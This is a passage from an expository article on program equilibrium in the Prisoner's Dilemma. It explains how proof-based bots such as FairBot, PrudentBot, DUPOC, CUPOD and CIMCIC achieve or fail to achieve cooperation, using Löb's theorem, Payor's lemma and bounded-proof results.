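Row already gets 2, so none of these is an improvement. The same holds for Column, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium. Switching to DefectBot raises Row's payoff against CooperateBot, but lowers it by 2 against FairBot.

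Lin and colleagues work through the first and third cases but not the second. An example of the second is a program that cooperates unless PA proves 0 = 1. It always cooperates, but PA can't prove this, because the proof would establish PA's consistency. FairBot therefore defects against it.

They also assume in the third case that a consistent proof system can't prove a false statement. The third case needs soundness, because consistency only rules out contradictions. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent system, because PA can't refute that axiom. Suppose a FairBot uses this system and meets a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. The opponent always defects, but the axiom implies that it will cooperate, so FairBot finds the proof, cooperates and gets −1.

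### Different texts and different proof systems

In the derivation for two FairBots, only the first line depends on the programs' source code, and it depends only on what the code does. Adding a comment doesn't affect that line. Rewriting one of the programs in another language doesn't affect it either, as long as PA can still prove how the new version behaves.

CliqueBot has no such tolerance. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard wrote his CliqueBot in BASIC, while McAfee defined his as a formula in recursion theory. Each was written to cooperate with its own kind, but neither would recognise the other, so both would defect. The table compares what the owners of CliqueBot and FairBot get against several opponents.

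| Opponent | CliqueBot's owner gets | FairBot's owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| **An exact copy** | 2 | 2 |
| **The owner's program with a comment added** | 0 | 2 |
| **The owner's program in another language** | 0 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 2 |

CliqueBot comes out ahead only against CooperateBot.

Barasz and colleagues also prove that FairBot treats two programs alike if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. FairBot only needs a proof about its opponent's move in the current game, so it doesn't have to decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, which no procedure can do.

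Players who rely on proofs don't have to agree on a program text beforehand. In his 2010 post, Slepnev imagined a human-made AI cooperating with "an extraterrestrial crystalloid AI". He later tried to specify how much two programs could differ and still cooperate. His draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* defines a set of programs by two conditions. First, a program in the set never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Second, there is a short proof that the program will cooperate with any opponent if it can prove, within a fixed length, that the two will make the same move. Any two programs in the set cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. Membership depends on what can be proved about a program, so a player can write a qualifying program without having seen any of the others.

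The two FairBots don't need to use the same proof system. Suppose each uses some extension of PA, and let □ still mean "provable in PA". If PA proves A, then the second FairBot's system also proves A, because it includes PA, so the second FairBot cooperates. So □A → B still holds, and □B → A holds for the same reason. The other four lines stay the same. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example, in which one FairBot uses PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent and the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but the FairBots still cooperate, because the proof that they cooperate needs only PA, which both systems include. The FairBot that uses the inconsistency axiom is still a bad choice against other opponents, as the example in the previous section showed.

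Sometimes the shared part isn't enough. An ordinary FairBot and WaitFairBot defect on each other, as described earlier, because WaitFairBot's cooperation also depends on PA's consistency. But if FairBot has PA's consistency as an axiom, the only remaining condition is FairBot's own, so the circular proof succeeds and both programs cooperate. *Comparing Payor & Löb* regards this sensitivity as a weakness of cooperation through Löb's theorem. Someone confident that two proof systems are sound shouldn't care much which one they use, yet the choice can decide whether two programs cooperate.

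### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch published a simpler route to cooperation in a forum post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It relies on a lemma by James Payor:

**If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.**

The proof takes six lines, and PA proves each of them.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | True whatever x is |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, with necessitation and distributivity |
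| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4, with necessitation |
| 6 | x | Lines 5 and 3 |

This proof uses no self-referring sentence, and as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out, it doesn't use internal necessitation either. Critch puts the whole argument for cooperation at about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

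A second post by Critch, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma with a group of people. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch reads □x → x, "if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will", as a kind of trustworthiness. This doesn't hold automatically for people, who can misunderstand their own group. The lemma's assumption is that the group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy in this sense, and its conclusion is that the group does cooperate.

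To apply the lemma to programs, let E be "every program in the group cooperates". Each program looks for a proof of □E → E and cooperates if it finds one. If □(□E → E) holds, every program finds its proof, so E is true. This implication is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x, so PA proves E and all the programs cooperate. Critch states the theorem for three programs, which may use different proof systems. Three programs also cooperate if each looks directly for a proof that the others will cooperate, but the argument then involves more layers of programs reasoning about one another.

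These programs differ slightly from FairBot. FairBot's code directly gives □x → x, the premise of Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma needs a stronger premise, and deriving it from FairBot's code would take Löb's theorem again. The simplification therefore comes partly from choosing a program that fits the lemma.

The new programs are just as safe. If one of them cooperates, it has found a proof of □E → E. By Löb's theorem there is also a proof of E, and since the proof system is sound, every other program cooperates too. Löb's theorem is no longer needed to show that the programs cooperate, but it is still a convenient way to show that nobody can exploit them.

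A comment under Critch's first post examines a version for two programs. This program cooperates exactly when it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates", or in symbols, A ↔ □(□A → B). This is equivalent to FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B. If B is provable, then so is □A → B. Conversely, suppose the program finds a proof of □A → B and therefore cooperates. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it proves □A and therefore B. The program thus cooperates with the same opponents as FairBot, although it searches for a different proof.

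Another commenter worried that a program could satisfy the group's rule by proving that there is *no* proof of E, since □E → E would then be true automatically. The program would cooperate because it had shown that an argument for cooperation was impossible. This can't happen, because a consistent PA never proves that a claim is unprovable.

The two approaches also suggest different accounts of why the programs cooperate. In Löb's version, the programs cooperate because there is a proof that they will. One participant in the discussion objected that this is a poor model of a decision, and wanted agents that recognise mutual cooperation as possible and then choose it. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, believing in a good outcome brings it about with Löb's theorem, while trusting in it does so with Payor's lemma.

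Payor's lemma may also be useful for programs that can rely only on probabilities. Löb's theorem is known to fail in theories where a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about its own probabilities. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Payor's lemma is much easier to adapt to that setting because it requires so little of □.

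## PrudentBot: refusing to cooperate with CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get 3 against CooperateBot, where FairBot gets only 2, while still cooperating with FairBot and with copies of itself. PrudentBot adds a second check to FairBot's:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent_source):
    if (PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot.source) == C"
        and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot.source) == D"):
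        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. The second check separates opponents that cooperate conditionally from those that would cooperate even with DefectBot. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it never returns C without a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

| Opponent | First check | Second check | PrudentBot's move | PrudentBot's owner gets | Opponent's owner gets |
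|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | Fails | Passes | D | 0 | 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | Passes | Fails | D | 3 | −1 |
| **FairBot** | Passes | Passes | C | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | Passes | Passes | C | 2 | 2 |

The two failures in the table follow from soundness. PA can't prove the false claim that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 can't prove the false claim that CooperateBot defects.

FairBot passes the second check because PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA also proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would then be inconsistent, which PA+1 rules out with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The PA+1 proof is a finite text, so PA can verify that it follows the rules of PA+1 without accepting that axiom.

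PA can therefore prove that FairBot passes the second check, so only the first remains. Let A be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and B be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot". PA proves □B → A and □A → B, which is the first line of the derivation for two FairBots. The other lines follow as before, so both programs cooperate.

The argument for two PrudentBots is almost the same. PrudentBot also needs a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates in order to cooperate with DefectBot, so PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Each copy therefore passes the other's second check, and the circular proof then shows that they cooperate with each other.

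Two PrudentBots form a program equilibrium, and so do a PrudentBot and a FairBot, because the programs are unexploitable and their owners already get 2. PrudentBot and CooperateBot don't form one, because CooperateBot's owner gets −1 and could get 2 by submitting FairBot instead.

### Why the second check uses PA+1

If both checks used PA, FairBot would fail the second one, because PA never proves that a FairBot defects, as the previous section explained. A copy of PrudentBot would fail it for the same reason, so PrudentBot would get 0 against both.

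Using PA+1 for both checks would restore cooperation with FairBot, but not between two copies of PrudentBot. To prove that a copy defects against DefectBot, PA+1 would have to rule out a faulty proof in PA+1, which it can't do because it can't prove its own consistency. The second check therefore needs a system that can prove the consistency of the system used for the first.

PrudentBot's second check can use a system stronger than PA+1. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and so on. Consider a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. An ordinary FairBot cooperates with it, but PrudentBot doesn't, because PA+1 can't prove that this opponent defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA+2 for its second check, it would find the proof and the two would cooperate. PrudentBot's safety depends only on the first check, so a stronger system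 for the second lets it potentially cooperate with more agents without making it less safe, as Barasz and colleagues note.

### Why PrudentBot needs a third program

DefectBot takes no part in the game between PrudentBot and its opponent, so it may seem odd to bring it in. Barasz and colleagues prove that a large class of programs can't do without some third program. They define a *modal agent* as a program whose move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. CliqueBot isn't, because it compares texts. A modal agent of rank 0 has nothing on its list and can reason only about the opponent's move towards itself. The theorem is:

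**If X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.**

To see why, suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X's move depends only on what is provable about the opponent's move towards X, which is the same in both cases. X must therefore treat the two opponents alike, even though they treat other programs differently.

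The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* objects to the use of a third program, because an opponent running on a real computer might detect that it was facing DefectBot rather than the program it expected, and investigate instead of playing. The post proposes a program that considers only the actual match and uses a weak proof system, W, and a strong one, S. The program cooperates if S proves that its opponent will cooperate and W does not prove this. It defects against CooperateBot, because even W can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. Two copies cooperate with each other if S is strong enough to prove that W's search fails.

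According to the post, this program should also cooperate with some FairBots. One reader pointed out that if W is PA and the FairBot also uses PA, both defect. Giving FairBot a stronger proof system doesn't help. If FairBot cooperated, its search would have succeeded, and PA can verify any successful search. W would then prove that FairBot cooperates, so the program would defect. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so both must defect. Limiting the length of W's proofs might avoid the problem, because the program could then miss the proof that FairBot cooperates but still find the very short proof that CooperateBot does.

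### Whether to spare CooperateBot

One argument for exploiting opponents like CooperateBot follows from a general remark by Binmore, which Barasz and colleagues quote when introducing games between programs. Binmore compares a player who can reason only about opponents like itself to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had also played correctly. Binmore writes that rational behaviour "should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents", a capacity that FairBot lacks.

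In bridge, though, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, PrudentBot's owner gains 1 and CooperateBot's owner loses 3, so the total payoff falls from 4 to 2. Binmore's argument shows what a player should do to maximise its own payoff, but a player who gives enough weight to the other's payoff would still cooperate with CooperateBot.

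Barasz and colleagues consider whether FairBot's willingness to cooperate with CooperateBot is "a feature, not a bug", and they answer with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out. You would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make you ill enough to need hospital, where it might cause a full outbreak. You know that it almost certainly won't mutate. These payoffs put you in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, and the virus is a CooperateBot. Cooperating would mean going out and infecting your friends in return for the virus not making you sicker.

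Barasz and colleagues argue that things in the world aren't labelled as agents or non-agents, and that almost anything that seems to pursue a goal could be described as a CooperateBot in some suitable game. A rule of always repaying cooperation would then require absurd favours that almost nobody would do.

The example is persuasive because nobody owes a virus anything. Barasz and colleagues say that the host might well negotiate with a virus that could predict the host's actions and mutate accordingly. They also say that if the host cared about viruses as much as about friends, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that both points apply much more to people than to viruses. The example therefore supports defecting against a CooperateBot that is merely part of the environment, but it doesn't settle how to treat a person who cooperates with everyone. PrudentBot's two checks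 give the same results in both cases. A second reader of *Yet More Modal Combat* thought that its program had "gone too far" by defecting against people who obviously cooperate.

Exploiting CooperateBot is also not always worthwhile. If a fraction x of opponents are CooperateBots and the rest are DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots, then PrudentBot earns x more per game than FairBot on average. Critch and colleagues point out that the second proof search uses additional resources. PrudentBot is worth using in this population only if x is greater than the value of those resources per game.

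Some opponents choose their move based on how a program treats CooperateBot. TitForTatBot, which Duclaux and colleagues study, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. It cooperates with a FairBot that has a large enough proof budget, but it and PrudentBot defect against each other. PrudentBot's owner then gets 0 instead of the 2 that FairBot's owner would get, so meeting one TitForTatBot cancels the gain from meeting two CooperateBots.

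### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

Philosophers had this argument two decades before PrudentBot. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson built "moral robots" to compete with amoral ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma and other games. The robots were programs that could recognise each other's strategies. Danielson started from David Gauthier's conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. As *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) recounts, he objected that even if reason requires cooperating with players whose cooperation depends on one's own, this doesn't rule out exploiting those who will cooperate anyway.

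Danielson therefore proposed the *reciprocal cooperator*, which cooperates if the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and otherwise defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Danielson's approximation of this strategy does as well as an approximation of Gauthier's when playing against itself, unconditional defectors or Gauthier's strategy. It does better against unconditional cooperators, where it would get 3 instead of 2 with the payoffs used here. Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

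PrudentBot resembles the reciprocal cooperator, but it checks what the opponent does against DefectBot, whereas Danielson's rule depends on what the opponent would do if the player using the rule defected. Suppose an opponent defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everything else. It passes both of PrudentBot's checks, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2. But this opponent would have cooperated even if PrudentBot had defected, so a player following Danielson's rule would defect and get 3.

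Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". According to Philipps, Danielson answered by considering what happens to a society over time. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, and players who defect whenever it benefits them exploit those unconditional cooperators. Tolerating the unconditional cooperators therefore helps the exploiters. Reciprocal cooperators would drive both groups out, like a farmer who kills the rabbits in the fields so that the foxes have nothing to eat.

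The payoffs here fit the first part of this answer. Among these four opponents, DefectBot scores points only against CooperateBot, where it gets 3. It gets 0 against FairBot, PrudentBot and another DefectBot.

Philipps, a legal philosopher, thinks the argument fails once real people replace the rabbits, because it would then imply that we should get rid of asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of their main target. Philipps compares it to Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury, which Philipps takes to be that usurers, like pike among carp, do good by making people less sluggish and more responsible for themselves. In Philipps's view, a state that considered itself bound by such reasoning would have given up as a moral entity. Philipps still takes Danielson's work seriously, because people use arguments of this form in law and politics.

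CooperateBot's owner gets −1 against PrudentBot, the same as against DefectBot, so replacing defectors with PrudentBots doesn't help an owner who keeps using CooperateBot. If the owner can switch to FairBot, the loss may be brief and everyone may end up with 2. Otherwise, the policy of exploiting CooperateBots works only by eliminating the people it is meant to protect from exploiters. Danielson's argument also doesn't show that this policy is the only way to deprive defectors of income. Other players could punish the defectors instead, as the later section on tournaments discusses.

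People may not want to exploit a kind opponent. *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) discusses evidence from bargaining and public goods experiments that people's preferences depend partly on how altruistic their opponents seem. If people prefer to treat altruists well, their payoffs for exploiting CooperateBot would be lower than those in the table, and the game might not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

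### No program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against the four opponents in the first table, but no program can do as well as possible against all opponents. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X gets at most 0 against that opponent, while any other program could get 3 by defecting.

That opponent singles out X by its text. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, but Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding a best program even among them.

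TrollBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. To get more than 0 against TrollBot, a program must therefore cooperate with DefectBot, which gets it −1 against DefectBot instead of 0, so no program can do its best against both. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

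JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. The ideal response is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which earns 2 against FairBot and 3 against JustBot. A program that compares source code can do this, but a modal agent can't, because FairBot and JustBot make the same move against every opponent. So no modal agent gets more than 2 against JustBot.

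The WaitFairBot described earlier belongs to a family with one member for each whole number K. Each member cooperates only if PA+K proves that the opponent will cooperate and PA+K is consistent, which PA+K itself can't prove. A modal agent uses only finitely many of these proof systems, so what it can prove is limited. According to Barasz and colleagues, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. A FairBot with a stronger proof system can achieve mutual cooperation with more members of the family, but never with all of them. CooperateBot gets 2 against every member of the family, but −1 against DefectBot.

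Barasz and colleagues nevertheless suggest that PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some of these ignore predictions about their opponents, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, and others use them sensibly, as FairBot and PrudentBot do. Barasz and colleagues had no formal definition of which opponents to expect, and left open whether some useful standard of optimality exists.

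### PrudentBot with a proof budget

The original PrudentBot can search through proofs of any length. In 2022 Critch and colleagues posed the open problem of whether a version with limited computing power exists. Duclaux and colleagues answered in 2026 by defining PrudentBot(k), which makes both checks in the same proof system and considers only proofs of at most k symbols. They showed that it defects against CooperateBot whenever k is large enough. It is much harder to determine whether PrudentBot(k) cooperates with itself.

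For two copies to cooperate, each must prove within k symbols that the other defects against DefectBot. The other copy defects because its own search, also limited to k symbols, finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Each copy therefore needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails.

Such a proof doesn't always exist. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, making the proved statement false, which is impossible in a sound system. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, so "AntiBot defects against itself" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. A proof that the search fails must also be longer than k symbols, or so close to k that adding the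 few steps from there to AntiBot's move would exceed the limit.

AntiBot refers to itself in an awkward way, and the claim PrudentBot(k) needs might be easier to prove. It is closely related to the claim that the proof system cannot prove a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. Despite Gödel's theorem, the system can prove this for a particular n by checking every string up to that length. But that proof is enormous, and nobody knows how short the shortest one is. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that its length must be at least n raised to some positive power. This lower bound doesn't settle whether about n symbols are enough, which Duclaux and colleagues call the *bounded consistency problem*.

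They prove that if PrudentBot(k) can find the proof it needs, then the proof system can also prove, in about k symbols, that it contains no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long. The table gives the payoff to PrudentBot(k)'s owner for each of the two possible results.

| Opponent | If the needed proof is too long | If it fits within k symbols |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 3 |
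| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot with the same budget** | 0 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot(k)** | 0 | 2 |

If the proof fits within the budget, PrudentBot(k) behaves towards these four opponents as the original does. If it doesn't, PrudentBot(k) defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues test it on, including itself. A FairBot with the same budget would then do better against copies of itself, even though it cooperates with CooperateBot.

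A designer could try to avoid the problem by giving the second search a budget large enough to fit a proof that checks every string of up to k symbols. This would play the same role as the move from PA to PA+1. Barasz and colleagues say that their theorems hold for programs with limited searches if the designer chooses the right parameters. But the number of strings to check grows exponentially with k, so the second search would need a vastly larger budget than the first, and the program would gain only 1 against opponents who would have cooperated anyway.

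## FairBots with a limited proof budget, and agents that give the benefit of the doubt

Nobody could run the FairBot described so far, because it needs an oracle to tell it when no proof exists. Limiting proofs to a budget of k symbols solves this problem, because a program can check every string of at most that length and stop. Critch (2016) worked out how such a FairBot plays against itself. Critch and colleagues call it **DUPOC(k)**, "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with **CUPOD(k)**, "cooperate unless proof of defection". Below, S stands for the proof system.

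```
def DUPOC_k(opponent_source):
    if S proves "opponent(DUPOC_k.source) == C" within k symbols:
        return C
    else:
        return D

def CUPOD_k(opponent_source):
    if S proves "opponent(CUPOD_k.source) == D" within k symbols:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

If the proof system is sound, DUPOC is unexploitable, like FairBot, so its owner never gets −1. Soundness also ensures that CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, so the other player never gets −1. CUPOD's owner, however, can get −1. For example, CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten symbols. With a budget of a billion symbols, CUPOD finds the proof and defects, and both players get 0.

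With a tiny proof budget, two CUPODs cooperate with each other. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and "CUPOD(10) defects against CUPOD(10)" is already longer than ten symbols. Neither program can find a proof that the other defects, so both cooperate. Two DUPOCs with the same budget also find no proof, so they both defect. Large budgets reverse these results, even though CUPOD looks like the kinder program and, as Critch and colleagues report, many readers expected it to achieve mutual cooperation more easily.

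| Programs | Tiny budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Two DUPOCs** | Both defect, 0 each | Both cooperate, 2 each |
| **Two CUPODs** | Both cooperate, 2 each | Both defect, 0 each |

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The results for large budgets come from a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of the length of proofs. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p[k] be a statement that mentions the number k. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

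**Suppose S proves that, for every k above some number k₁, □ₖp[k] → p[k]. Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k above k₂, p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.**

For DUPOC, let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". The theorem applies for the same reason as with the unlimited FairBot, which is that a proof of p[k] within the budget would make DUPOC(k) cooperate. For every large enough k, such a proof exists, so both copies find it and cooperate.

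For CUPOD, let p[k] be "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, CUPOD(k) finds it and defects. The theorem therefore applies again, and both copies defect. It applies whether or not p[k] describes a good outcome for the players.

The proof follows the one for the original theorem, with a budget attached to each step. It uses a sentence L[k] that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]", where g(k) is much smaller than k. A proof of L[k] within g(k) symbols would yield a somewhat longer proof of p[k]. If that longer proof fits within k symbols, then p[k] is true by the theorem's assumption. So if L[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, p[k] is true. This conditional is equivalent to L[k], so the argument proves L[k].

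The argument itself must also fit within g(k) symbols, and it does once k is large. As with the proof that CooperateBot cooperates, a single general argument covers every k, and its length grows only where it writes out k. Raising the budget from a million to a billion symbols makes it a thousand times larger but adds only three digits to the argument each time the number appears.

### Why most computer scientists guess wrong

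In several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC(k) does against itself when k is large. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the program would defect. These figures are rough counts from the talks, not survey results.

Most of the guesses came from the same infinite regress that makes cooperation between unlimited FairBots look impossible. A proof that followed this regress would be endless and exceed any budget. The actual proof replaces the endless chain with the self-reference in L[k]. It makes a general claim about what would happen *if* a short proof existed, and such a claim can be brief.

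Some people instead tried to derive the answer for k from the answers for smaller budgets, as one might with a repeated game. This fails because DUPOC(k) looks for a proof about DUPOC(k), not about a version with a smaller budget. Others noticed that cooperation and defection both looked consistent and concluded that no proof could decide between them.

None of these people could see a short proof, so they concluded that there wasn't one. DUPOC checks every string within its budget, so it finds any proof that fits, even one that nobody in the audience can think of. The audience's answer is correct for small budgets, where the proof doesn't fit.

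### When DUPOC meets CUPOD

In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Löb's theorem doesn't obviously apply, because nobody had found a statement about this pair whose provability would make it true. Critch and colleagues also pointed out a gap in a symmetry argument for the conjecture. The argument is that the two programs are mirror images, so they should make opposite moves, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. But exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the proof system represents C as 1 and D as 0, for instance, a statement about one move could have a shorter proof than the matching statement about the other.

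Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 by designing a proof system that treats the two moves alike. It consists of Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each move, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1. The axiom doesn't specify which is which. The payoffs don't appear in the system at all, so nothing in it marks cooperation as the better outcome. The argument then has five steps:

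1. Take any proof and exchange the two symbols throughout. The rules of logic work the same way for both symbols, the axioms of Peano arithmetic mention neither, and the extra axiom still says the same thing. The result is a valid proof of the exchanged statement, and it has exactly the same length.
2. Exchange C and D everywhere in DUPOC(k), including in the statement it tries to prove. The result is CUPOD(k).
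3. Now exchange C and D in both programs in any match. By step 1, each new program's search succeeds exactly when the original's did. Each new program therefore makes the opposite move to the original.
4. In a match between DUPOC and CUPOD, this exchange turns each program into the other. The new match is the old one with the players' seats swapped. CUPOD's move is therefore the opposite of DUPOC's.
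5. One program cooperates and the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

The difficult part is how a statement in arithmetic refers to a program. Such statements usually use the program's code number, but exchanging the symbols for the two moves doesn't change that number. A statement about DUPOC would still be about DUPOC after the exchange, and step 3 would fail. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a name that contains the symbols for the moves. They take the code number of the program or its mirror image, whichever is smaller, and add an instruction for filling in the two moves. Exchanging the symbols in DUPOC's name then produces CUPOD's name.

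The result holds for every budget, including small ones. It also implies that in this system two CUPODs defect on each other at exactly the budgets where two DUPOCs cooperate. But Duclaux and colleagues prove it only for their own system, and the argument would still have the gap in a system that treats the moves differently.

In this match, DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. Both statements are true, but both searches fail. Each statement is true only because the program it describes fails to find a proof, and a proof of that failure can be too long for the same budget, as with the limited PrudentBot.

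### How fair is DUPOC?

DUPOC's owner gets 3 against CUPOD, and CUPOD's owner gets −1. DefectBot and a CUPOD with a tiny budget would get the same payoffs. An earlier section described how a FairBot can exploit a cooperator whose code is too tangled to analyse. CUPOD's code is short and plain, but DUPOC still can't find a proof that CUPOD cooperates, because CUPOD's cooperation depends on *not* finding a proof that DUPOC defects.

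According to Critch and colleagues, DUPOC cooperates, roughly, with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. More precisely, the opponent must *provably* follow this rule. CUPOD follows it if the proof system is sound, because a sound system that has a short proof that a program cooperates has no proof that it defects. But to prove this about CUPOD, DUPOC would have to prove that the proof system has no short contradictions. FairBot repays only cooperation that it can verify, and otherwise defects by default.

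The table shows what the owners of DUPOC and CUPOD get when all the programs have the same large budget.

| Opponent | DUPOC's owner gets | CUPOD's owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 |
| **DUPOC** | 2 | −1 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the players can submit only DUPOC or CUPOD. DUPOC earns exactly 3 more than CUPOD, whichever one the other player submits, so it strictly dominates. Both players therefore submit DUPOC, cooperate and get 2 each, whereas dominance in the original game leads both to defect. The outcome differs because DUPOC, the program that protects its own player, also cooperates with itself.

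### CIMCIC and the stand-off that doesn't happen

Critch and colleagues also define **CIMCIC(k)**, which stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that if it cooperates with its opponent, then the opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise, it defects.

CIMCIC is unexploitable. If it cooperates, it has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's. The proof system is sound, so this implication is true, and the opponent cooperates too.

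Two CIMCICs don't get stuck the way two people do when each says "I'll do it if you will" and then waits. CIMCIC doesn't need its opponent to move first. It needs a proof of A → B, and A → B is false only when A is true and B is false.

If the two programs are exact copies, A and B are the same sentence, so A → B has a very short proof. Critch and colleagues use the bounded version of Löb's theorem even in this case, but it is needed only when the programs have different texts. Suppose there is a short proof that both programs cooperate. It proves both A and B, so a few more lines give the first program a proof of A → B and the other a proof of B → A. Both programs therefore cooperate, provided that the extra lines fit within the budget. To leave room for them, Critch and colleagues apply the theorem to proofs of at most k/2 symbols. Since a short proof that both cooperate would make them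 cooperate, the theorem implies that such a proof exists for large k, and so both programs cooperate. The same reasoning shows that CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other.

CIMCIC's condition is weaker than its name suggests. A → B is true whenever B is true, whatever the reason, so CIMCIC cooperates with CooperateBot and its owner gets 2.

A → B is also true whenever A is false. If CIMCIC proved that it would defect, it would have a proof of A → B and would therefore cooperate. But then the proof system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. So CIMCIC never finds a proof that it will defect.

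It is still not known what CIMCIC does against CUPOD. CUPOD never exploits an opponent, so CIMCIC can't be the only one to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues give a condition under which each of the other three outcomes occurs. These conditions concern which short proofs exist, and Duclaux and colleagues relate them to the bounded consistency problem.

### DIMCID always defects

The loophole that is harmless in CIMCIC breaks a related program, **DIMCID(k)**, which Critch and colleagues designed to pre-empt exploitation. The name stands for "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent". If A now means that DIMCID cooperates and B means that its opponent cooperates, DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of A → not B, and otherwise cooperates. The paper left DIMCID's move against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. That sounds right, because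 CooperateBot never responds to cooperation with defection.

Duclaux and colleagues showed that this answer is wrong. DIMCID defects against any opponent once its budget is large enough, and the argument doesn't depend on the opponent's code. Let p be "DIMCID defects", which means that A is false. If p has a short proof, then A → not B has one that is only slightly longer, because an implication with a false first part is true. DIMCID finds that second proof and defects, so p is true. Since a short proof of p would make p true in this way, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

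DIMCID with a large budget therefore always defects, just as DefectBot does. Against CooperateBot, its owner gets 3 and the other player gets −1, instead of 2 each. Critch and colleagues were right that two copies of DIMCID defect against each other, and that DIMCID and CUPOD do too. They left its match with DUPOC as an open problem. Since DIMCID always defects, DUPOC can't find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect.

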